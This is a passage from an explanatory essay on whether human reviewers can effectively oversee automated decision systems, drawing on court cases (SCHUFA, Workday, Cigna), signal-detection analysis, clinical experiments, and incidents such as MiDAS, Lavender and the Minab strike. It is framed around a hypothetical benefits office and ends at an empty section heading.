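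SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends, awkwardly, on how other companies' staff behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it automatically but only as information at a bank that examines each application. A score supplier would need to learn how its customers use the score, perhaps by requiring them by contract to report this. The ruling fits the benefits office less neatly, because the office runs software it bought and so produces the scores itself. It could not blame the vendor for the decisions.

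In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He says the software discriminates by race, age and disability, and that it rejected him between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday replies that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that she found too little in it to support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that, after he amended it, Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it their traditional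 function of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her ruling relied heavily on the degree of automation and the software's authority over applications. Mobley did not have to prove his allegation at that stage.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. She noted that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The central issue was whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought the applicants could address this with common evidence, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The SCHUFA case, by contrast, depended on how much weight the lender gave the score.

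The case has since grown. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead, but dismissed a race claim and claims against Workday as a direct employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, note that the connection to California was that Workday allegedly designed and operated the screening tools there. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. She had already dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the dispute is now about the software's unequal effects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.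 She has not ruled on whether those effects exist.

Treating Workday as an agent would not release the employers, so a rejected applicant might be able to hold two organisations accountable. Someone would still have to trace the decision within each one. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says the reason given for some of her rejections was that she lacked a job's minimum requirements, although she met them. A recruiter may have entered the wrong requirement, or the software may have misread her application. If the employer kept its settings and Workday kept its logs, those records should show which happened.

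## Whether reviewers can see the errors

Permissions and logs can show that a reviewer had the power to reject a recommendation, but it is harder to find out whether the reviewer could tell that the recommendation was wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which outputs are wrong and count how many of them people catch. People tend to do badly in these experiments when they have only the information given to the software. They can do better when they know something else about the case, although there is less research on this.

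### Two kinds of mistake

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present or a scan contains a tumour. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to the people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error once they have some evidence of one. A simple accuracy score mixes the two.

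In the benefits office, the thing to detect is a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who rejected every file would catch all 200 wrong stops each week, so the catch rate means little unless one also counts the right stops that reviewers reverse. Suppose the reviewers reject 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
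| Recommendation is wrong (200) | 120 errors caught (hits) | 80 errors pass (misses) |
| Recommendation is right (1,800) | 90 sound decisions undone (false alarms) | 1,710 sound decisions stand |

Every file gives the reviewer some reason, strong or weak, to suspect a mistake. The reasons are usually stronger when the recommendation is wrong, but not always. A right recommendation can look suspicious because a scanned letter is hard to read, and a wrong one can look tidy. The reviewer rejects the recommendation if their suspicion passes a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion.

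Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the averages of the two groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, one can calculate sensitivity and bias from the hit rate H, which here is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For these reviewers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Their sensitivity is therefore about 1.9, where 0 would mean guessing. Their bias, c, is about 0.7, and a positive value means that they lean towards accepting the machine's output.

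The reviewers reduce the number of people who wrongly lose their payments from 200 to 80, but they also allow 90 people who no longer qualify to continue being paid. The total number of mistakes therefore falls only from 200 to 170.

A bias towards the machine is not necessarily a fault, because the machine is right nine times out of ten. With the same sensitivity and no bias at all, the reviewers would catch about 166 wrong stops but undo about 308 right ones. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

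best c = (1/d′) × ln[(right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)]

If wrongly stopping a payment were as bad as wrongly continuing one, the best bias would be about 1.2, and the reviewers would catch only 83 of the 200 errors. A bias of 0.7 makes sense if wrongly stopping a payment is about 2.4 times as bad, and no bias makes sense if it is nine times as bad. The office should decide openly how much worse it is, since otherwise each reviewer will decide privately and they will probably differ.

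Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the automated decisions moves their threshold, so they catch more wrong stops but also undo more right ones. Better information can reduce both kinds of mistake. If access to the missing medical certificates raised the reviewers' sensitivity from 1.9 to 3, and their bias stayed at 0.7, they would catch about 158 wrong stops and undo only about 25 right ones.

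Unfairness is harder to fit into this scheme because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, a difficulty that Laux raises and Langer and his co-authors also meet. If the software stops more women's payments than men's, a reviewer might consider that unfair in itself, or only if the software is also wrong about women more often. A reviewer can't see either pattern in a single file. Psychologists have long discussed discrimination in signal-detection terms, but *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes its measurements of how people detect it as a first step beyond using the theory only conceptually.

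### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

The most direct recent test of whether experts notice a failing system comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. They then heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90 per cent in the first block to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong.

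Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify the sound and state their confidence first, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call the second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before the AI can influence them.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors there and clearly did not follow it blindly. In the group that judged first, unassisted accuracy stayed stable throughout but accuracy was lower after seeing the AI's answers, so some of these doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

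Cognitive forcing did not help overall. In the last block, the doctors who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that as the AI got worse, the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the impressive figure they had heard at the start. The doctors may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

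After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

The trial has real limits. The doctors had little besides the recording, whereas in a clinic they would have met the patient and seen other test results. That extra information would probably help them catch errors, but fatigue and competing tasks would make errors harder to see. The AI also became unreliable far more abruptly than most systems do. Because the blocks always came in the same order, the researchers could not separate the effect of declining reliability from other effects of order.

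A slower decline may be nearly impossible for one person to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people had to spot a silent loss of 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability. Such a loss is hard to spot because error counts vary by chance. A system that is 90 per cent reliable makes about ten errors in 100 cases, but commonly three more or three fewer. Even someone who knew the correct answer to every case could easily mistake 15 errors for bad luck. A monitor who sees thousands of cases is much more likely to notice the decline, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should look for malfunctions at that scale.

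### Other experiments in which people missed errors

An older study found much stronger deference. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did considerably better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

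The study measured how radiologists in an experiment responded to advice labelled as AI, not how often today's products mislead them. Its design is still worth copying, because an office can also place known errors among ordinary cases.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, reported both rates needed to apply signal detection theory. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Treated as a single reviewer, the group had a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a bias of about 0.5. In the benefits office, reviewers with these rates would catch 100 wrong stops a week and undo about 300 right ones. Participants said they trusted the incorrect recommendations less, so some may have had doubts they did not act on.

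Discrimination may be harder still to detect. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated between candidates, and others from one designed to be fair. The two groups were about equally likely to follow the recommendations. People who treat both systems alike show no sensitivity to the discrimination, whatever their threshold for overriding the AI.

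In interviews afterwards, professionals told the researchers that they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and that they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. So the result may partly reflect what participants thought their job was. One would also expect this result if each person saw a few candidates and could not compare how the system treated whole groups.

### Michigan's fraud system

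In 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud by benefit claimants. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and could make a finding of fraud without a staff member examining the case. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Roughly 85 per cent of the about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the about 22,600 in which a person had taken some part.

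The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Staff may have received the cases where the evidence was stronger, or where the claimant had replied. The agency's figures also don't show how closely anyone looked at a file, but they do show that a person took part in about 10,000 false accusations of fraud.

The information that reached staff was often bad. MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked for one month and then lost the job might appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. To a staff member, the averaged earnings and the unanswered questionnaire would have looked like two reasons to agree with the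 software, but the software had produced both. A phone call to the employer or the claimant could have exposed the mistake.

### Cases in which reviewers did better

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, which Green cites. It studies Allegheny County's child-protection tool. Call workers there hear allegations of child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's risk. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

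The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The tool had changed how workers decided, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had planted these errors, and the decisions affected real families. The study does not show that workers caught every bad score, and a miscalculated score is a somewhat special kind of error, because workers might find it much harder to recognise a family that the tool would have misjudged even with perfect data.

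In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested Dutch citizens and civil servants for automation bias. They ran three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last with civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory software in childcare benefits had made them wary.

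This counts against the idea that officials defer especially to computers. It doesn't establish that they catch errors, because people might defer too much to both computers and humans. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found something close to that among physicians reading chest X-rays. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. It hardly matters to a claimant whether the reviewer's mistake came from trusting a machine or from trusting advice in general.

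Some apparent deference also disappears when researchers check what people would have done without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still made the matching mistake in 40 per cent of 47 consultations. The difference was not statistically significant, and many of these cases were probably difficult for everyone.

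*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their assisted diagnosis matched a wrong AI prediction 93 times, but in 81 of those their unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, about 0.2 per cent of all observations, the AI seems to have led them to change a correct diagnosis. This is reassuring about harm from the AI but less so about the pathologists as a safeguard, since a reviewer who independently makes the same mistake as the AI cannot catch it.

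### Why independent information matters

The call workers had information that the tool lacked because they had spoken to the person making the allegation. They could also look up the family's records, so they could check a score that made no sense against what they knew. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had a recording and a picture of it, and the mammogram readers had the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed. If an AI's answer conflicted with their impression of an ambiguous image, they could reasonably wonder whether they were wrong.

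*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied how much information radiologists received about the same kind of case. Contextual information that the AI did not have improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight overall, and they treated the predictions and their own readings as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A radiologist who counts one shadow on the lung twice will become too confident, and the error is worst when the shadow has misled both the radiologist and the AI.

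Some reviewers in these studies trusted the AI too little. Agarwal's radiologists underused it, and the heart-sound doctors overruled it too often when it was working well. In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the doctors using it were right 81 per cent of the time. Both groups needed a way to tell which outputs to doubt, and a general campaign against automation bias would have made them worse at that stage.

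The successes and failures differ in more than whether reviewers had independent information. The call workers did the job every day, whereas most experiments last an hour or so and involve invented cases. A low risk score for a family with a long history of serious allegations is also easier to spot than a slightly misread heart murmur. No experiment has given the same reviewers the same errors and varied all of these factors separately, so we can't conclude that independent information explains everything. But it fits the most results, and Agarwal and colleagues at least varied it directly.

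Practice does not necessarily teach reviewers to see errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Benefits reviewers may not even see such outcomes, because a claimant's successful appeal usually goes to another team. The office could at least send reviewers the results of appeals against benefit stops they approved.

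### Explanations

Reviewers may miss software's errors even when they are given explanations of its predictions. A study in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with breathing problems. MDedge reports that 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Some predictions were systematically biased, which made the clinicians less accurate. The explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, according to a doctor not involved in the study who spoke to MDedge.

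Today's systems explain their decisions in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than the pictures and charts of earlier ones. A study in *Nature Medicine* gave nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a polished explanation of a wrong diagnosis could mislead users. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

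An explanation can help a reviewer only if the reviewer can check it. "The claimant no longer meets the medical requirement" sounds like a reason but gives a benefits reviewer nothing to look up. The reviewer can check a statement such as "The claimant's file contains no medical certificate dated after March" by opening the file. A list of the documents the software read might be even more useful, because the reviewer could notice what was missing.

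### Confidence scores

If software reports how confident it is, reviewers can spend more effort on the doubtful cases. This works to the extent that the software's errors come with low confidence. It fails when the software lacks a relevant fact and doesn't detect that it is missing, as with the missing certificates, because it can then report complete confidence in a wrong answer. The heart-sound trial suggests a further danger, that a single reassuring figure for overall accuracy can stay in use after the conditions in which it was true have changed.

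Software can also be set to withhold uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this protected clinicians from some bad advice but led them to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). One possible reason is that people take a missing prediction as a sign that there is nothing to find. A benefits office that used this method would have to make it obvious that "no recommendation" means the prediction was too uncertain to show.

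Overseers seem to want to know where a system is weak. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge. Focusing the review this way is sensible if somebody has tested the system and knows its weaknesses. Otherwise, reviewers who look only at borderline cases will miss every wrong grade that the AI gave with high confidence.

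### Judging the case first

The heart-sound trial gives reason not to rely on a popular remedy, which is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the software's answer. When the doctors who judged first disagreed with the software, they had to choose between the two answers without help or new evidence, and they often chose the wrong one.

The same sequence looks far more successful in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. They had initially disagreed with the AI in only 13 of those 46 cases, so its recommendation could have led them to abandon a right answer at most 13 times.

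The AI in this study was very good, however, and the clinicians gained mainly by accepting its corrections. When they disagreed with it at first but then accepted its answer, they were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when they rejected its advice. The benefits office needs people to catch the AI's errors, and an AI's success at correcting people is no evidence that people can do this.

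Judging a case before seeing the recommendation probably helps most if the reviewer has separate information and does not have to settle any disagreement with the recommendation alone. The office could have a reviewer phone the claimant and record a view before the recommendation appears, then send any conflict to a colleague who examines the evidence behind both answers. Even if this caught no more errors, it would leave a record of the reviewer's independent judgement. Schlicker and colleagues also think the practice might preserve diagnostic skills, though it would take extra time.

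### Whether people and AI do better together

Gaube and colleagues define synergy as a person and a machine together outperforming either alone. They treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, beyond taking over when a system fails and correcting its errors. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for synergy in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

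Combining people with AI tended to produce gains when people were better than the AI on their own, and losses when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the results, which is consistent with the mixed evidence on each.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so the unfavourable case, in which the AI is already better than the person checking it, is now more common. In medicine, an analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working separately, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*,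 quoted in Medical Economics, argues that AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids when it consistently outperforms humans alone.

Whether a reviewer is worth having therefore depends on the standard of comparison. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. The doctors in their study did not beat the AI alone when it was working well, and did worse than doctors alone when it was not. The benefits reviewers in the worked example meet the first standard, because their final decisions are right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the software's recommendations. Testing them against the second would require asking them to decide some files without a recommendation.

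Total accuracy is also the wrong goal if some mistakes do more harm than others. Reviewers who lowered the office's overall accuracy to 89 per cent might still be worth keeping if they prevented most of the wrongful stops. The argument for using AI alone applies to tasks on which the AI is consistently better. That is plausible for reading a scan when the AI and the reviewer both have the full image, but not for benefits cases that depend on a certificate the software never receives.

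## Whether reviewers have enough time

Finding a missing medical certificate takes time. A benefits reviewer has to open the file, notice the gap and perhaps phone the claimant or her doctor. The office's five reviewers have 150 hours a week between them to check 2,000 recommendations, which is 4.5 minutes for each.

Whether 4.5 minutes is enough depends on how long a careful decision takes. Suppose the office timed some experienced reviewers and found that they needed an average of 20 minutes to read the file, compare it with the eligibility rules, make any phone calls and write down their reasons. It could then calculate how many reviewers it needs:

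reviewers needed = (cases per week × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × weekly review hours per reviewer)

Reviewing 2,000 cases would take 22.2 reviewers, so the office would need 23. If a software update doubled the number of recommendations and the office hired nobody, the time for each case would fall to two and a quarter minutes.

| Recommendations per week | Minutes per case with five reviewers | Reviewers needed for 20 minutes per case |
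|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 45 |

Some files also need more time than the average. If 200 files need 20 minutes each, the other 1,800 get less than three minutes each. And if reviewers must give written reasons only when they reject the software's decision, those who are behind will tend to accept it to save time.

Having too many cases is the easiest time problem to measure, and the office can solve it with more staff or fewer cases. People who supervise a live system may have only one thing to watch and still get too little warning. When errors are rare, people may have plenty of time but stop checking carefully.

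### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some of the shortest documented reviews come from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news outlet ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. According to internal company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that the company considers good reasons for it. If the codes do not match, one of the company's medical directors signs the denial. Former employees said the directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described signing 50 in ten seconds.

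Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found that the test was justified. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

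Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, checks them only after treatment, and lets doctors resubmit denied claims with a corrected code. These points suggest that a wrong denial does limited harm. They do not answer the complaint about speed, because the company gives no figure of its own for review time and no medical director has to see the 94 per cent of claims that are paid automatically.

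Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in July 2023. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' part in the process kept this promise. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), saying it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also thought a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

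At that stage the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". This denial matters little for the question of time, since a doctor can fail to check a simple list just as easily as a complex model.

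The case is still open. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

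The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research by Ben Wagner on content moderators who check posts that a large social network's algorithm has flagged. They typically get a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human control when there was very little.

### Reported approval times for Lavender

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza to bomb. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The report relied on unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts *Fortune* could not verify (Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). The officers said the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate,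 yet they spent just seconds on each target. One put the time at about 20 seconds, as quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza* (2024). At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The officers reportedly used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check might catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to examine other evidence.

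A later *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported more varied review times, from three minutes to five hours, for recommendations from Lavender and a related system, the Gospel. But at the start of the war the army reduced the pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. The investigation and the earlier account may describe different units or months.

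The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects the claim that its systems select targets. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. Under its rules, an analyst must assess the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The statement, last updated in October 2026, sets out what staff are supposed to do but gives no review times. Both sides agree that analysts use Lavender, but the reported review times depend entirely on unnamed sources.

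### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who took part in it.

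US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent approving a target, because planners had drawn up the list beforehand and several teams could work at once. According to the officials, preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, but staff did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data.

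The military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One US analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

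Someone with a few minutes and a recent satellite picture could probably have seen that the site needed a closer look. But the rush was only one of several causes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, so they might not have used extra time to check for it themselves. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. (It has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, according to a person familiar with the work.)

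Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. That can be true even if nobody with that authority looked at the evidence that the building was a school. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

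### Too little warning

Hiring more people does not help when a live system gives its supervisor too little warning. The alert in the Tempe crash came about 0.2 seconds before impact, and a second employee would have received it no sooner.

A poorly designed screen can use up the warning time reviewers have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The crew's screen did not clearly show which way the aircraft was heading, or show its speed at all, so they had to compare figures by hand and do calculations in their heads, on scrap paper or on a calculator.

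The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, asks whether the organisation measures its operators' average reaction time. That figure is most useful when compared with how much warning the system gives. If operators need four seconds to understand an alert and act on it, and the system gives them one second, they are not a safeguard, however attentive they are. The designer then has to provide an earlier alert or have the system take a safe action without them.

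A much easier solution for the benefits office is to keep paying until a reviewer has finished. The situation imposes no deadline on the review, so any deadline comes from the office itself.

### Attention when errors are rare

More time does not solve a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. If the machine can weigh more information than a person can, and faster, the supervisor cannot check its reasoning as it works and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

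Bainbridge also cited research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. It suggested that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

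Benefits reviewers open a new file every few minutes, so their job is less monotonous than Mackworth's test. It is closer to experiments on visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also learned to give up sooner on pictures where they saw nothing. After later experiments, the same group attributed most of the effect to people needing more evidence before they would report a tool.

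An office that improves its software therefore cannot rely on the catch rate it measured with the old software. At present each benefits reviewer sees about 40 wrong recommendations a week. If the vendor cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, each would see about four, and might well become worse at spotting them. Suppose the catch rate fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The better software would still be well worth having, because in total only 12 wrong stops a week would get past the reviewers, compared with 80 before.

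To keep reviewers alert, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests giving them some cases to decide without the algorithm and mixing in people the algorithm did not select, so that they cannot assume every file is suspect. The EDPS checklist includes rotating operators between tasks, setting a maximum workload for each shift and regularly planting simulated errors. Planted errors make mistakes less rare but take up review time. A hundred extra files a week, at 4.5 minutes each, would use 7.5 of the office's 150 hours.

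### When a short review is enough

A reviewer can sometimes check a decision properly in a few seconds. If a benefit ends on a child's eighteenth birthday, for example, the reviewer only has to compare two dates. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time and says that decisions with less serious consequences may need less time. A legal minimum for every case would waste time on simple date checks and might still be too short for a disputed disability claim. Reviewers could also meet it by leaving a file open while they did something else.

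Cigna's defence of PxDx is partly an argument of this kind. Confirming that two codes do not match does take about a second. But the denial letters told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, and judging that is a different and harder task. The outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial did it by reading his medical record. A short review is therefore adequate only for what the reviewer checks, and the organisation should not claim that the reviewer has decided anything more.

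Sorting cases by risk can free time for the hard ones. Suppose the benefits office picked out 300 recommendations a week that involved illness, conflicting records or a large loss of income. It could spend 20 minutes on each and still have about one minute and 46 seconds for each of the other 1,700. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses but wants more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently. That would at least double the time spent reviewing those decisions.

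The sorting may have the same blind spot as the software. If the vendor's system decides which cases are easy and never receives medical certificates, it may send the claimants with missing certificates to the short queue. The office should give a random sample of the easy cases the full 20 minutes. If reviewers find many errors in the sample, the office has sorted the cases badly.

### How an office could justify its review time

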